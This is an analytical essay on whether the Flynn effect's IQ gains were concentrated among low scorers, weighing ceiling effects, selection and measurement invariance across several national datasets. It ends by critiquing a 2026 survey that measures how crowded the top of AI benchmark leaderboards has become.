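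In the 2005 paper, a score of 8 or 9 requires more than 53 correct answers out of 78, and fewer than 15% of men achieved that in any year. Teasdale and Owen conclude that able men always had considerable room to improve. A ceiling also affects the count of men above 53 less than it affects an average, because a man who improves from 50 correct answers to 56 enters the top group whether or not the test has harder items. If men just below the cutoff had improved as much as weak scorers, far more of them should have crossed it.

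Scores also fell after the peak in 1998, and the share of men in the top group dropped from 14.4% to 11.7% by 2004. A ceiling effect can't explain this decline, although it can hide gains.

The left skew can arise without a ceiling if men in the middle of the distribution gain nearly as much as those at the bottom and only those at the top gain less. The upper half is then compressed, which leaves the lower tail relatively long. This pattern matches the 1989 finding of more moderately high scores but no more very high ones. Gains that shrank steadily from bottom to top would instead narrow the whole curve and keep it symmetrical. The skew is therefore evidence against the idea that only the lower half improved, but it can't show whether the ablest men really gained less or a ceiling hid their gains.

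A ceiling on the total score is an unlikely explanation for the Danish pattern, but ceilings on the four short subtests may have contributed. A man can run out of hard items on one subtest long before his total nears the maximum of 78. Someone who solves all 19 matrix puzzles and 35 of the other 59 items scores 54, and any further improvement at matrices will not show. Teasdale and Owen did not have subtest scores for the whole period, but their paper *Forty-year secular trends in cognitive abilities* (2000) found that the small gains of the preceding ten years came primarily from a test of visuo-spatial ability. Either the other abilities had stopped improving, or the other subtests had become too easy to show improvement.

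### Spanish children and an unknown maximum

Roberto Colom and colleagues compared Spanish children tested in 1970 with an equivalent sample tested about 30 years later. Wikipedia gives the average gain as 9.7 IQ points. The gains were concentrated in the lower and middle parts of the distribution and negligible at the very top, according to the study's abstract, which is reproduced in the blog post *Better nutrition of less privileged causes generational IQ gains* (Dienekes, 2004).

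Williams gives the raw scores at ten percentiles, and the highest is 67. He doesn't give the maximum possible score, which matters a great deal. The last three columns below apply the simple item curve from item response theory to these scores, assuming that every item is equally difficult. On that assumption,

ability = ln(score / (maximum − score)),

and the columns show the gain in ability if the maximum was 68, 70 or 80.

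| Percentile | 1970 | 1999 | Raw gain | Ability gain, maximum 68 | Maximum 70 | Maximum 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 39 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 5th | 37 | 45 | 8 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 15th | 42 | 49 | 7 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 25th | 45 | 51 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 35th | 48 | 53 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 45th | 50 | 54 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 65th | 53 | 57 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
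| 85th | 58 | 61 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 95th | 62 | 64 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 99th | 66 | 67 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

With a maximum score of 80, the gains in ability still shrink over most of the range as the percentile rises, much as the raw gains do. With a maximum of 70, they are nearly constant from the 45th percentile upward, so a ceiling would explain the whole decline in raw gains in the upper half. With a maximum of 68, the largest gain in ability is at the 99th percentile, although that result depends on a single raw point.

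The lower half is harder to explain this way. With a maximum score of 70, if everyone had gained 0.33 units of ability, the 1st percentile would have risen by about 6 raw points instead of 9. The excess suggests that weaker children really improved more. But the calculation treats all items as equally hard. A test with many easy items, fewer medium ones and very few hard ones could produce the entire decline from 9 points to 1 even if all the children had improved equally. Ruling that out would require the children's answers to individual items.

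The Independent's *We're all Einsteins now* describes the children as seven-year-old boys and reports that deprived boys gained nine times as much as the other group. The ratio probably comes from the gains of 9 points at the 1st percentile and 1 point at the 99th. If so, the newspaper treated low scorers and poor children as the same group, although the percentiles in Williams's table rank children only by score.

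### Mixed results from Britain and elsewhere

The British psychologist Richard Lynn reported gains by percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a family of tests in which people complete abstract patterns. Williams gives Lynn's figures for the Standard version and the Coloured version, an easier test for young children.

| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
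| Standard Progressive Matrices | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Coloured Progressive Matrices | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The lack of gain at the 95th percentile of the Standard test is weak evidence that the most able children had stopped improving. Teasdale and Owen say that this test, unlike the Danish one, lacks room for gains at high levels. On the Coloured test, the 95th percentile did gain, but less than half as much as the 5th.

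Prospect describes a 2009 study led by James Flynn that compared British teenagers' scores on the same test in 1980 and 2008. The average fell by two points, and scores in the top half fell by as much as six, which erased that group's gains from the previous two decades. A ceiling can't explain these results because, on this account, the test recorded both a rise and a fall in able teenagers' scores.

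Williams also reviews conflicting results from elsewhere. Kağıtçıbaşı and Biricik found a gain of 23 points in remote villages. In cities, poorer groups gained 7.4 points, more than richer groups. In Brazil, Colom found larger gains among urban children than rural ones, and concluded that whatever was raising scores had affected the more intelligent children more. These comparisons group people by where they live or how well off they are, so they are only indirect evidence of how much high and low scorers gained.

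### What the spread of scores can show

Flynn argued that the gains had occurred at every level of ability because "score variance remains unchanged over time" (quoted in Williams). Equal gains for everyone would leave the variance unchanged, while larger gains among weak scorers would have narrowed the gap with strong scorers and reduced it.

If the spread of scores has not changed, there is less reason to suspect either a ceiling or a concentration of gains at the low end, since both reduce variance. This evidence isn't conclusive, because on a test with a floor, an equal improvement in everyone's ability can widen the spread of scores, which could cancel out a real narrowing of differences in ability.

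The larger difficulty is that variance has not stayed the same everywhere. Pietschnig and Voracek list studies that found it falling in Austria, Denmark, Norway, Spain and the United States, and others that found no fall. They conclude that falling variance may have played a role in only some countries. Flynn's argument holds where variance was stable, but it can't be extended to Denmark or Spain.

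The American psychologist Joseph Rodgers pointed out that the mean score can rise when only the lower part of the distribution moves up, which shrinks the variance. Rowe and Rodgers (2002) discussed variance again in *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means*, a critique of a theory by Flynn and the economist William Dickens. According to that theory, small advantages lead people into more stimulating environments, which raise their ability further.

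If test scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and everyone in the lower half moves halfway from their old score to 100, the mean rises by 3.0 points and the standard deviation falls to about 11.5. The median and every score above it stay the same. A researcher who looked only at the mean would see a gain equal to about ten years of the ordinary Flynn effect.

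Even if everyone below the median rose to 100, the mean would increase by only 6.0 points, but the Danish mean rose by 8.9 and the Spanish one by 9.7. The Danish scores were symmetrically distributed at the start, so the upper half must have gained as well. The Spanish percentiles show this directly, with gains of 4 raw points at the 65th percentile and 3 at the 85th. On the tests' own scales, it is defensible to say that the gains in both countries were mostly in the lower half, but not that they were confined to it.

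### Why nutrition and schooling would help weak scorers most

Better nutrition should help malnourished children much more than well-fed children. If malnourished children tend to have low scores, the largest gains will be at the bottom of the distribution. Colom and colleagues contrasted this with cognitive stimulation, such as a more demanding everyday environment, which they expected to raise scores throughout the distribution. They took the decline in gains from the bottom to the top as support for the nutrition hypothesis. That inference assumes the decline is real, so using the nutrition hypothesis as evidence against a ceiling effect would be circular.

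School reforms aimed at people who would otherwise get the least schooling lead to a similar prediction. Teasdale and Owen point to changes in Denmark after the Second World War, including more pre-school care, a later school-leaving age and more resources for children with special needs. Hegelund and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that education benefited people with low childhood intelligence most and that the benefit declined after upper-secondary school. Median education rose from 9 years among men born in 1940 to 11 years among those born in 1980.

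Neither schooling nor nutrition explains the gains by itself. Williams notes that pre-school children have gained about as much as adults in some studies, and ordinary schooling can't have caused those gains. Nutrition alone should have produced about equal gains at every age, but Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains among adults than among children.

Researchers often use height as a rough record of nutrition, and the average height of Danish conscripts rose from 175 to 180 centimetres over the same birth years. Norwegian data, however, are a problem for the nutrition hypothesis. Brookings' *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016), a set of slides, cites Flynn's finding that Norwegian height grew mostly at the upper end of its distribution, while IQ gains were greatest at the lower end. The slides also note that Americans stopped growing taller around 1952, but their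 IQ scores kept rising. Williams replies that nutrition could have affected both height and IQ even if they didn't change so closely in time. That is a fair answer to the American dates, but it doesn't explain why Norwegian gains in height and IQ were largest at opposite ends of their distributions.

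## Harder tests and item-level checks of human score gains

In Denmark and Spain, the most able people seem to have gained the least, but the tests may have had too few hard items to show larger gains. A harder test would address this problem, and American universities have been giving one to able schoolchildren for about 50 years. *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025) explains that they use it to find out how much challenge a child needs. Three decades of these scores also provide evidence about the Flynn effect.

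### Above-level testing

Above-level testing means giving able children a test written for older students, so that they do not reach its ceiling. Duke University Talent Identification Program's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018), a fact sheet for parents and teachers, compares an ordinary school test to a four-foot measuring stick, which can't show the height of a taller child. It gives the example of three pupils who have near-perfect scores on a test for their own grade but very different scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam for students four or five years older.

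On the simple item curve, two children with abilities of 3 and 4 would score only 2.9 percentage points apart on items of difficulty 0, but 23.1 points apart on items of difficulty 3.

Most twelve-year-olds would score near the floor of the SAT, so university talent searches invite children to take it who have already done very well on a test for their own grade, typically scoring in the top 5%. According to the Duke fact sheet, higher scores go with greater accomplishments in adulthood even among the top 1% of pupils.

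### Thirty years of scores from the top 5%

In *The Flynn effect puzzle*, Wai and Putallaz (2011) analysed about 1.7 million talent-search scores from 1981 to 2010. Seventh-graders had taken the SAT or the ACT, both university entrance exams. Fifth- and sixth-graders had taken the EXPLORE, an easier test that was still meant for older pupils. Scores among these pupils, the top 5%, rose at about the same rate as scores in the general population. Boys and girls both gained, the younger pupils' gains resembled the seventh-graders', and scores still appeared to be rising at the end of the period.

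Nearly all of the gain was in mathematics. *Studying Intellectual Outliers*, a follow-up article by Wai, Putallaz and Makel (2012) quoted in Reason's *The Smart Are Getting Smarter and More Girls Are Good At Math*, reports that mathematics scores on the three tests rose by the equivalent of 0.33 IQ points a year, with small gains or none on the other measures. From 1981 to 2010 that rate would add up to nearly 10 points. The weak verbal gains among able children match a trend in the general population, where Pietschnig and Voracek found that gains on knowledge-based tests had almost stopped after 1987.

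This is the clearest evidence that strong performers' scores can rise when the test's ceiling is high enough. Wai and Putallaz also conclude that the entire curve has probably been rising at a constant rate. Their evidence for this is less direct, because they had no scores from the lower half of the population on these tests and had to compare their mathematics results with other researchers' results on IQ tests.

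That comparison depends on the unit. IQ points are fractions of a standard deviation, and a selected group usually has a smaller standard deviation than the whole population. For example, a 20-point rise on the SAT's scale equals 3.0 IQ points if the standard deviation is 100 and 4.3 if it is 70.

### Who entered the talent search

An article on Hoagies' Gifted, a website about gifted children, sensibly requires studies of this kind to use tests that measure comparable things and have high enough ceilings, and samples free of selection bias. The Duke scores easily meet the ceiling requirement, but selection is a problem. The children came from 16 states in the southeastern US, according to Business Insider's *More Proof That IQ Levels Are Rising*, and had qualified and chosen to take part. The mix of children who did so could easily have changed in 30 years.

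Such a change could hide gains as well as exaggerate them. Suppose ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the search admits everyone above 124.7, the top 5%. The entrants then average 130.9.

| | Children who qualify | Entrants' average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 130.9 | |
| Everyone gains 10 points, same cutoff | 16% | 132.6 | +1.7 |
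| Nobody gains, search admits only the top 3% | 3% | 134.0 | +3.1 |

With a fixed cutoff, most of a 10-point gain does not show up in the entrants' average, because the search now admits many children who would previously have missed out. Wai, Putallaz and Makel note that gifted programmes often do keep the same cutoff for years, and suggest that this may be why they have been identifying more gifted pupils. If a search became more selective, its entrants' average would rise even without a real gain.

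The pattern across subjects is some evidence against the second possibility. Children who are good at mathematics tend to be good at verbal tests too, so a more selective search should have raised both scores. It could explain a rise in mathematics alone only if it drew in more mathematically able children in particular, or if something else pulled verbal scores down. A changing balance of boys and girls can't be the whole explanation either, because both groups gained.

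The mathematics scores may also not have meant the same thing in 2010 as in 1981, which is a harder objection to answer. The College Board revised the SAT more than once in that time, and schools changed how they taught the subject. *Putting the Flynn effect under the microscope*, a study of American children's answers to individual mathematics questions from the mid-1980s to 2004, found that pass rates rose by ten percentage points or more on some items and stayed flat or fell on others. One possible explanation, from a forum discussion of the study, is that schools had moved from rote computation towards conceptual understanding, so children got better at flexible reasoning and worse at standard procedures. Able children may have benefited from the same shift, in which case their gains would be real improvements in the kind of mathematics that the tests rewarded, but not necessarily in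 general intelligence.

### Losses among high scorers

In some data, scores fell at the top. *IQ decline and Piaget*, a 2018 paper by James Flynn and the British psychologist Michael Shayer, collects several cases. Its abstract (much of it quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Flynn effect in reverse does the rot start at the top?*) reports a "decimation among high scorers" in Britain on three Piagetian tests and losses at all levels on a fourth. These tests are based on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how children's reasoning develops. One of them, Volume & Heaviness, comes from a British survey of 1975–76. *Thirty years on* (Shayer, Ginsburg and Coe, 2007) compared its norms with results up to 2003.

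A small, uniform decline in scores can sharply reduce the number of high scorers, so a sharp fall in that number does not by itself show that the top declined more than the rest. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone loses 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 IQ points, the share above 130 falls by more than half, from 2.3% to 1.1%, while the share above 100 falls only from 50% to 38%.

Flynn and Shayer also suggest that ability below the median may have risen while top scores fell, which a uniform decline could not produce. The British results on Raven's matrices suggest a similar pattern. According to a press report quoted in Bet On It's *British Flynn Effect Reverses*, the upper half lost six points on average while the overall average fell by just over two. If so, the lower half must have gained nearly two. The nutrition hypothesis doesn't predict this kind of low-end gain, since better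 nutrition wouldn't explain the upper half's decline.

### American adolescents on old and new norms

The opposite pattern appears in the United States. Platt, Keyes and colleagues (2019), in *The Flynn effect for fluid IQ may not generalize to all ages*, used the scores of 10,073 adolescents aged 13 to 18 who took a 48-item matrix test between 2001 and 2004. They converted each adolescent's single raw score to an IQ twice, using norms from 1989 and new norms from about 2003. If the population had improved in the meantime, the old norms would give the higher IQ.

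The average rose by only 0.09 points a decade. The next table divides the adolescents by their IQ on the 1989 norms. Platt and colleagues adjusted the changes in the last column for family background and other characteristics.

| IQ on 1989 norms | Adolescents | Mean, 1989 norms | Mean, 2003 norms | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or below | 949 | 61.8 | 68.9 | −4.86 |
| 71–75 | 316 | 72.9 | 76.1 | −2.35 |
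| 76–79 | 325 | 77.4 | 79.3 | −1.18 |
| 80–89 | 1,166 | 84.8 | 85.5 | −0.35 |
| 90–99 | 1,961 | 95.1 | 94.5 | +0.56 |
| 100–109 | 2,584 | 104.5 | 104.0 | +0.47 |
| 110–119 | 1,845 | 113.6 | 112.8 | +0.45 |
| 120–124 | 408 | 121.9 | 120.0 | +1.16 |
| 125–129 | 254 | 126.6 | 123.9 | +1.64 |
| 130 or above | 240 | 134.1 | 128.2 | +3.53 |

If the scores are taken at face value, the lowest scorers lost nearly five points a decade and the highest scorers gained three and a half. Thirteen-year-olds gained 2.3 points a decade, while 18-year-olds lost 1.6, and the highest scorers gained much more at ages 13 to 15 than at 16 to 18. Platt and colleagues suggest that people with high fluid intelligence may have been best able to benefit from social progress. Poverty and parental education made no meaningful difference to the trend, so any such benefit was not simply due to wealth.

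There are good reasons to doubt the size of these effects. Between IQs of 80 and 119, where three-quarters of the adolescents were, no group's average changed by more than 0.6 points a decade. Almost all the change was in the tails, where the 1989 norms rest on very few people. The 1989 sample included only 509 people aged 13 to 19, so about a dozen of them would be at 70 or below if scores followed a bell curve. The publisher smoothed the norms by pooling data from all age groups, which helps but makes the result depend on the smoothing. The confidence interval that Platt and colleagues report for the weakest group, −4.9 to −4.8, reflects how much the change varied among the adolescents tested in 2001–04 but leaves out any error in the 1989 norms.

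The number of very low scorers is also suspicious. About 9% of the adolescents, before weighting, scored 70 or below on the 1989 norms, when a little over 2% should have. Such an increase in 14 years, with no change in the average, would be extraordinary. It seems more likely that the old norms were wrong at the bottom, or that some adolescents didn't try very hard on a test that came with a psychiatric survey. The two sets of norms also came from slightly different statistical procedures. If one procedure spread the scores out more than the other, the table would show losses at the bottom and gains at the top even if ability had not changed.

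The question matters in practice because the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities advises examiners to subtract three points for each decade since a test's norms were set. Someone who scores 72 on ten-year-old norms therefore counts as 69, just under the usual cutoff for intellectual disability, which can matter a great deal in American death-penalty cases. On the figures above, an examiner should instead add about two points at that level. Platt and colleagues say the evidence is too weak to justify different corrections for different levels of ability, which seems right.

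Earlier work on low scorers doesn't resolve the matter. Platt and colleagues cite a study of nearly 9,000 American schoolchildren by Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003), in which pupils with IQs below 80 were more likely to be classed as disabled after their schools switched to a newly normed test. This implies that the ordinary Flynn effect holds at the low end. A 2014 meta-analysis by Lisa Trahan and others is weak evidence for either side, because Platt and colleagues cite it as finding no Flynn effect among people with low IQs, while a team at the University of Vienna lists it among works that found larger gains at the low end.

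### Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers

In *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025), the Vienna team of Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues analysed the scores of 204 Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers who had passed a demanding selection process between 1992 and 2016. Scores rose on all 12 subtests between 1992 and 2007, and seven of the rises were statistically significant. From 1992 to 2012, scores rose on nine of the ten subtests still in use. Only three subtests remained by 2016, and scores on one of them, verbal analogies, had fallen by 3.0 points a decade.

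These gains count against the idea that above-average performers had stopped improving. But the group was less exceptional than the selection process suggests, averaging about 108 on the individual subtests. Some estimates are also too large to believe, such as 23.7 points a decade on verbal arithmetic, and Oberleiter and colleagues warn against taking the biggest ones literally. As with the Duke children, a change in how strictly the air force selected people could have raised or hidden the gains. The archive didn't include answers to individual items, so the researchers could not check whether the subtests worked the same way throughout.

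### The same score in two generations

That check tests for measurement invariance, which fails when equally able people from two generations have different expected scores. Two items of the type used by Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, show how it can fail. In each, the test-taker has to find the next letter.

- a y b y c y d y _
- a b b a c d d c e f f _

The answer to both is e. In the first series, the y never changes and the other letters follow the alphabet. In the second, no letter stays constant, and the solver has to see that the letters come in groups of four and that the last letter of each group repeats the first. Fox and Mitchum classify items like the second as more abstract because letters that have the same role in different groups have nothing visible in common.

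Suppose two people from different generations both have ability 0. The first item has a difficulty of −1 for both, so each has a 73% chance of solving it. The second has a difficulty of 1 for the earlier generation but 0 for the later one, because schools and puzzles have since made hidden groupings familiar. The chance of solving it therefore rises from 27% to 50%. On a test with ten items of each kind, the expected score rises from 10.0 to 12.3, although the two people have the same ability.

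Spotting hidden groupings is an ability too, and it has improved. But when invariance fails, the rise in the total score can't be read as an equal rise in whatever the total measured before.

Fox and Mitchum found this pattern in real answers. They compared 511 Californians born from 1899 to 1920 with 723 born from 1921 to 1940. All were aged 58 to 79 when they took a letter-series test and a similar test that used months and days. The later generation scored about 6 IQ points higher. Among people at the same overall level, the later-born did better on the part of performance that depended on abstraction.

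People from both generations earned the highest abstraction scores, which might suggest that only weaker test-takers had improved. Fox and Mitchum advise caution because even the hardest items required fairly little abstraction, so their measure of abstraction may itself have had a ceiling.

Changes in particular items can also move the apparent gains from one end of the distribution to the other. In the next table, ability stays the same and one item becomes one unit easier.

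| Ability | Easy item (difficulty −2 to −3) | Hard item (difficulty 2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% to 73% | 2% to 5% |
| 0 | 88% to 95% | 12% to 27% |
| 2 | 98% to 99% | 50% to 73% |

When the easy items on a test become easier, weaker test-takers benefit more, as in the reading trial that Gilbert and colleagues analysed, but the advantage goes to stronger test-takers if the hard items become easier. Changes in the difficulty of particular items could therefore explain both the Spanish percentiles and the American gains in the top 5%, even though those results differ so much, and this explanation can't be ruled out without the item-level answers.

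### How often invariance fails

Measurement invariance often fails when generations are compared. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues examined five datasets. Three were Dutch: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, a set of aptitude tests from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The others came from Estonia and from Teasdale and Owen's work on Danish conscripts. If a rise in the underlying abilities explained the gains, scores on each subtest should have risen in proportion to how strongly it reflects those abilities. Some rose by more or less than that, and the researchers concluded that invariance across generations was untenable.

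The bias they found was uniform, meaning it added about the same amount to a subtest's score at every level of ability. Uniform bias makes the average gain unreliable as a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't by itself narrow the spread of scores. It therefore casts more doubt on the average gain in Denmark than on the narrower spread of Danish scores.

Bias can also produce a false decline. French scores on an adult intelligence test appeared to fall between 1999 and 2009, and researchers reported a reverse Flynn effect. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) describes a later analysis of the same data, which traced the fall to items that worked differently for the later sample. Some of the reported losses among top scorers could have the same cause, especially on tests of particular facts or school topics.

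The low-end pattern sometimes remains when researchers analyse individual items. In 2013 Jakob Pietschnig, Ulrich Tran and Martin Voracek used item response theory to study gains on knowledge-based tests. They summarised their conclusions in the subtitle, "Rodgers' hypothesis yes, Brand's hypothesis perhaps." Rodgers had pointed to the lower part of the distribution, and Christopher Brand had proposed that people had become more willing to guess. Oberleiter and colleagues list the study among those that found larger gains at the low end.

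### Austrian tests that passed the check

The best evidence that low-end gains can be real comes from recent Austrian data. A 2024 study led by Sandra Oberleiter, summarised in her and her colleagues' paper on pilots, followed representative samples of the Austrian population from 2005 to 2024 and used only subtests that had passed a check for measurement invariance. Scores rose on every subtest, the spread of ability shrank, and the correlations between subtests weakened, with the strength of their shared general factor falling by up to 7%.

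Oberleiter and colleagues mostly attribute the weaker correlations to specialisation. They compare the population to a decathlete who concentrates on one event, so that results in that event become a poorer predictor of results in the other nine. But specialisation alone should widen the spread of scores on each subtest, because people would differ more in their particular skills. A shrinking spread fits better with low scorers catching up.

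Correlations between subtests can fall when people of lower ability catch up, because general ability then varies less. Suppose half the variance in every subtest comes from general ability and half from skills specific to that subtest, so that any two subtests correlate at 0.50. If the standard deviation of general ability falls by 10%, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the standard deviation of scores on each subtest falls by about 5%. Oberleiter and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower distribution could have contributed to the weaker correlations.

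Another Austrian study found only limited evidence of weaker correlations. Andrzejewski and colleagues compared 1,392 people who took a 112-item test in 2005, 2011 or 2018. Scores rose in every domain, by the equivalent of 3 to 14 IQ points over the whole period. The share of variance explained by a single general factor fell from 90.8% to 89.2%, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the fall could be chance. The researchers had item-level answers only for 2011 and 2018, so their check for invariance doesn't cover the 2005 results.

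Passing an invariance check doesn't rule out a ceiling either. Invariance means that the items work the same way for both generations, but an invariant test can still have too few hard items. The ceiling would then shrink the spread of scores and weaken the correlations, just as they would if low scorers had really caught up. The Austrian narrowing is more credible than the Spanish one because a change in the meaning of the items can't easily explain it, but it would be more convincing if it also appeared on an above-level test.

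The Flynn effect is not concentrated in the lower half of the score distribution everywhere. In the United States, the top 5% gained in mathematics for three decades, and the best data on adolescents show no larger gains among low scorers. Larger gains at the low end are better understood as specific to certain countries and periods, with Denmark and Austria the strongest cases. Part of the pattern is probably an artefact, especially on tests such as the Standard Progressive Matrices that leave able people little room to improve their scores. The size of the artefact is unknown because none of these studies had everything needed to measure it: representative samples from two generations, enough hard items for the top few per cent, and everyone's answers to each item.

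## Surveys of AI leaderboards

AI leaderboards, which list models by their benchmark scores, gain new entries every few months, whereas researchers studying the Flynn effect have to wait a generation for a second set of scores. Researchers can therefore use leaderboards to check how many benchmarks still separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested 60 text benchmarks this way and found that 29 were highly saturated, though that count depends heavily on how they estimated the noise in the scores.

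### How the survey defined saturation

Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. These mentioned 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had public documentation, clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added a few from heavily cited papers and from targeted searches, such as searches for multilingual tests. The final 60 ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years. Because of the five-report rule, the survey mostly covers popular benchmarks.

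They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and the best score is near the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, and it may start separating models again when better ones arrive. In slides about the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that can end after a breakthrough in model design.

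The definition leaves out human performance because many benchmarks have no reliable human score, and because a test can still separate models long after they outperform people.

### The saturation index

To measure how crowded the top of a leaderboard is, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

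saturation index = exp(−R²).

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions, and m is the effective number of items. If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. The next table lists the values of R for each label.

| Label | Saturation index | R |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | 0.32 or less |
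| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

In the usual standard error formula, m would be the number of items, n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n instead, so that the size of the test doesn't dominate the result.

Suppose the top model scores 95% on a benchmark of 400 items and the fifth scores 93%. The effective number of items is 20, the standard error of the gap is 7.5 percentage points, and R is 0.27. The index is about 0.93, which is "very high". With the same scores but all 400 items in the formula, the standard error is 1.7 points, R is 1.19 and the index is about 0.24, or "low".

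This happens in practice. Akhtar and colleagues describe five benchmarks in detail, and all five would get a different label if every item counted. The last two columns below repeat the calculation with every item included.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | R | Index | R, all items | Index, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
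| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.01 |

Some allowance for extra noise is reasonable, because items may come in clusters and leaderboards often combine results that different people obtained with different prompts. But the square-root rule makes a very large allowance. It would cut the 9,622 items of the reading benchmark DROP to 98, whereas the clustering that Miller found there has the same effect as cutting them to about 1,070.

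A benchmark does not necessarily work well just because its label drops to "low" when all the items count. Suppose five equally able models each answer a separate set of 400 items. By chance alone, the gap between the best and worst scores would average about 1.6 standard errors. An R of 1.6 gives an index of about 0.07, so the benchmark would usually be labeled "low" even though the models are equally able.

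Akhtar and colleagues also give a conventional 95% test, which treats the first and fifth models as statistically alike if R is below 1.96. In the 400-item example, the two models are alike by this test whichever item count is used in the formula. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of only 0.02, so nearly every benchmark with a label above "very low" can no longer separate its first and fifth models by this test. The figure of 29 out of 60 is best understood as a count of the benchmarks with the most crowded leaderboards under one convention about noise. Of the 29, 14 had an index of 0.9 or more.

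### Age, size and hidden test sets

Akhtar and colleagues studied why some benchmarks saturate sooner than others. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had a saturation index of 0.7 or more, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest.

This trend is not statistically significant. The rates of the two outer groups differ by 12 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference would be about 16 points if each group had about 20 benchmarks. The paper's abstract nevertheless states without qualification that saturation increases with age.

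A regression that included age, test size, popularity, language, answer format and several other properties provides better support. Age and test size had the most consistent associations with the index. The regression accounted for about 88% of the variation, but a model with so many properties and only 60 benchmarks can fit the data closely without being able to predict new cases.

The result for test size also follows partly from the formula. With scores of 95% and 93%, the index is 0.93 on a 400-item benchmark and 0.70 on a 10,000-item one, even though the gap between the models is the same. The advice to write more items is sound even without the survey, because larger tests measure small gaps more precisely.

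Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's age matters because developers repeatedly optimise their models against the same fixed target, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older benchmarks for weaker models. A test that was suitably hard in 2019 would have too few hard items for a 2025 model even if no developer had looked at it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow individual benchmarks over time and compare heavily used ones with equally hard ones that developers had used less.

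The survey found no sign that keeping test items private delays saturation. This is weak evidence, because very few of the benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues counted four in one version of the paper and eight in another. If two of four private benchmarks were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 7% to 93%, which is too wide to show whether keeping items private is very effective or useless.

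There is also good reason not to expect much from keeping test items secret. Secrecy protects a benchmark against contamination, which occurs when test items or close copies end up in a model's training data, but it doesn't stop models from getting better at the task or make easy items harder.

Open-ended questions resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones. This comparison is more informative because the groups were larger (31 and 28 benchmarks) and similar in age, but it would usually have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points in saturation rates. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger. Popularity, measured by citations, also made little difference. Adjusted for age, its correlation with the saturation index was only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

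Who wrote the items may matter more. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though Akhtar and colleagues caution that age could still distort this comparison. Some expert-written benchmarks, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), still separated the top models. These exceptions may not last. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) gives 92.5% as the best reported score by August 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles.

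### Crowded leaderboards below the ceiling

The saturation index measures only the first half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they used the highest score any model had achieved. By that standard the best model is always at the ceiling, even if it scores only 9%.

The formula has no other safeguard against this. If the top model scored 7% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth scored 5%, the index would be 0.93, the same as for scores of 95% and 93%, because s(1 − s) is the same at both ends. Models at the floor of a test far too hard for them would therefore count as "very highly" saturated. So would models scoring near 50%, where the same two-point gap gives an index of 0.98.

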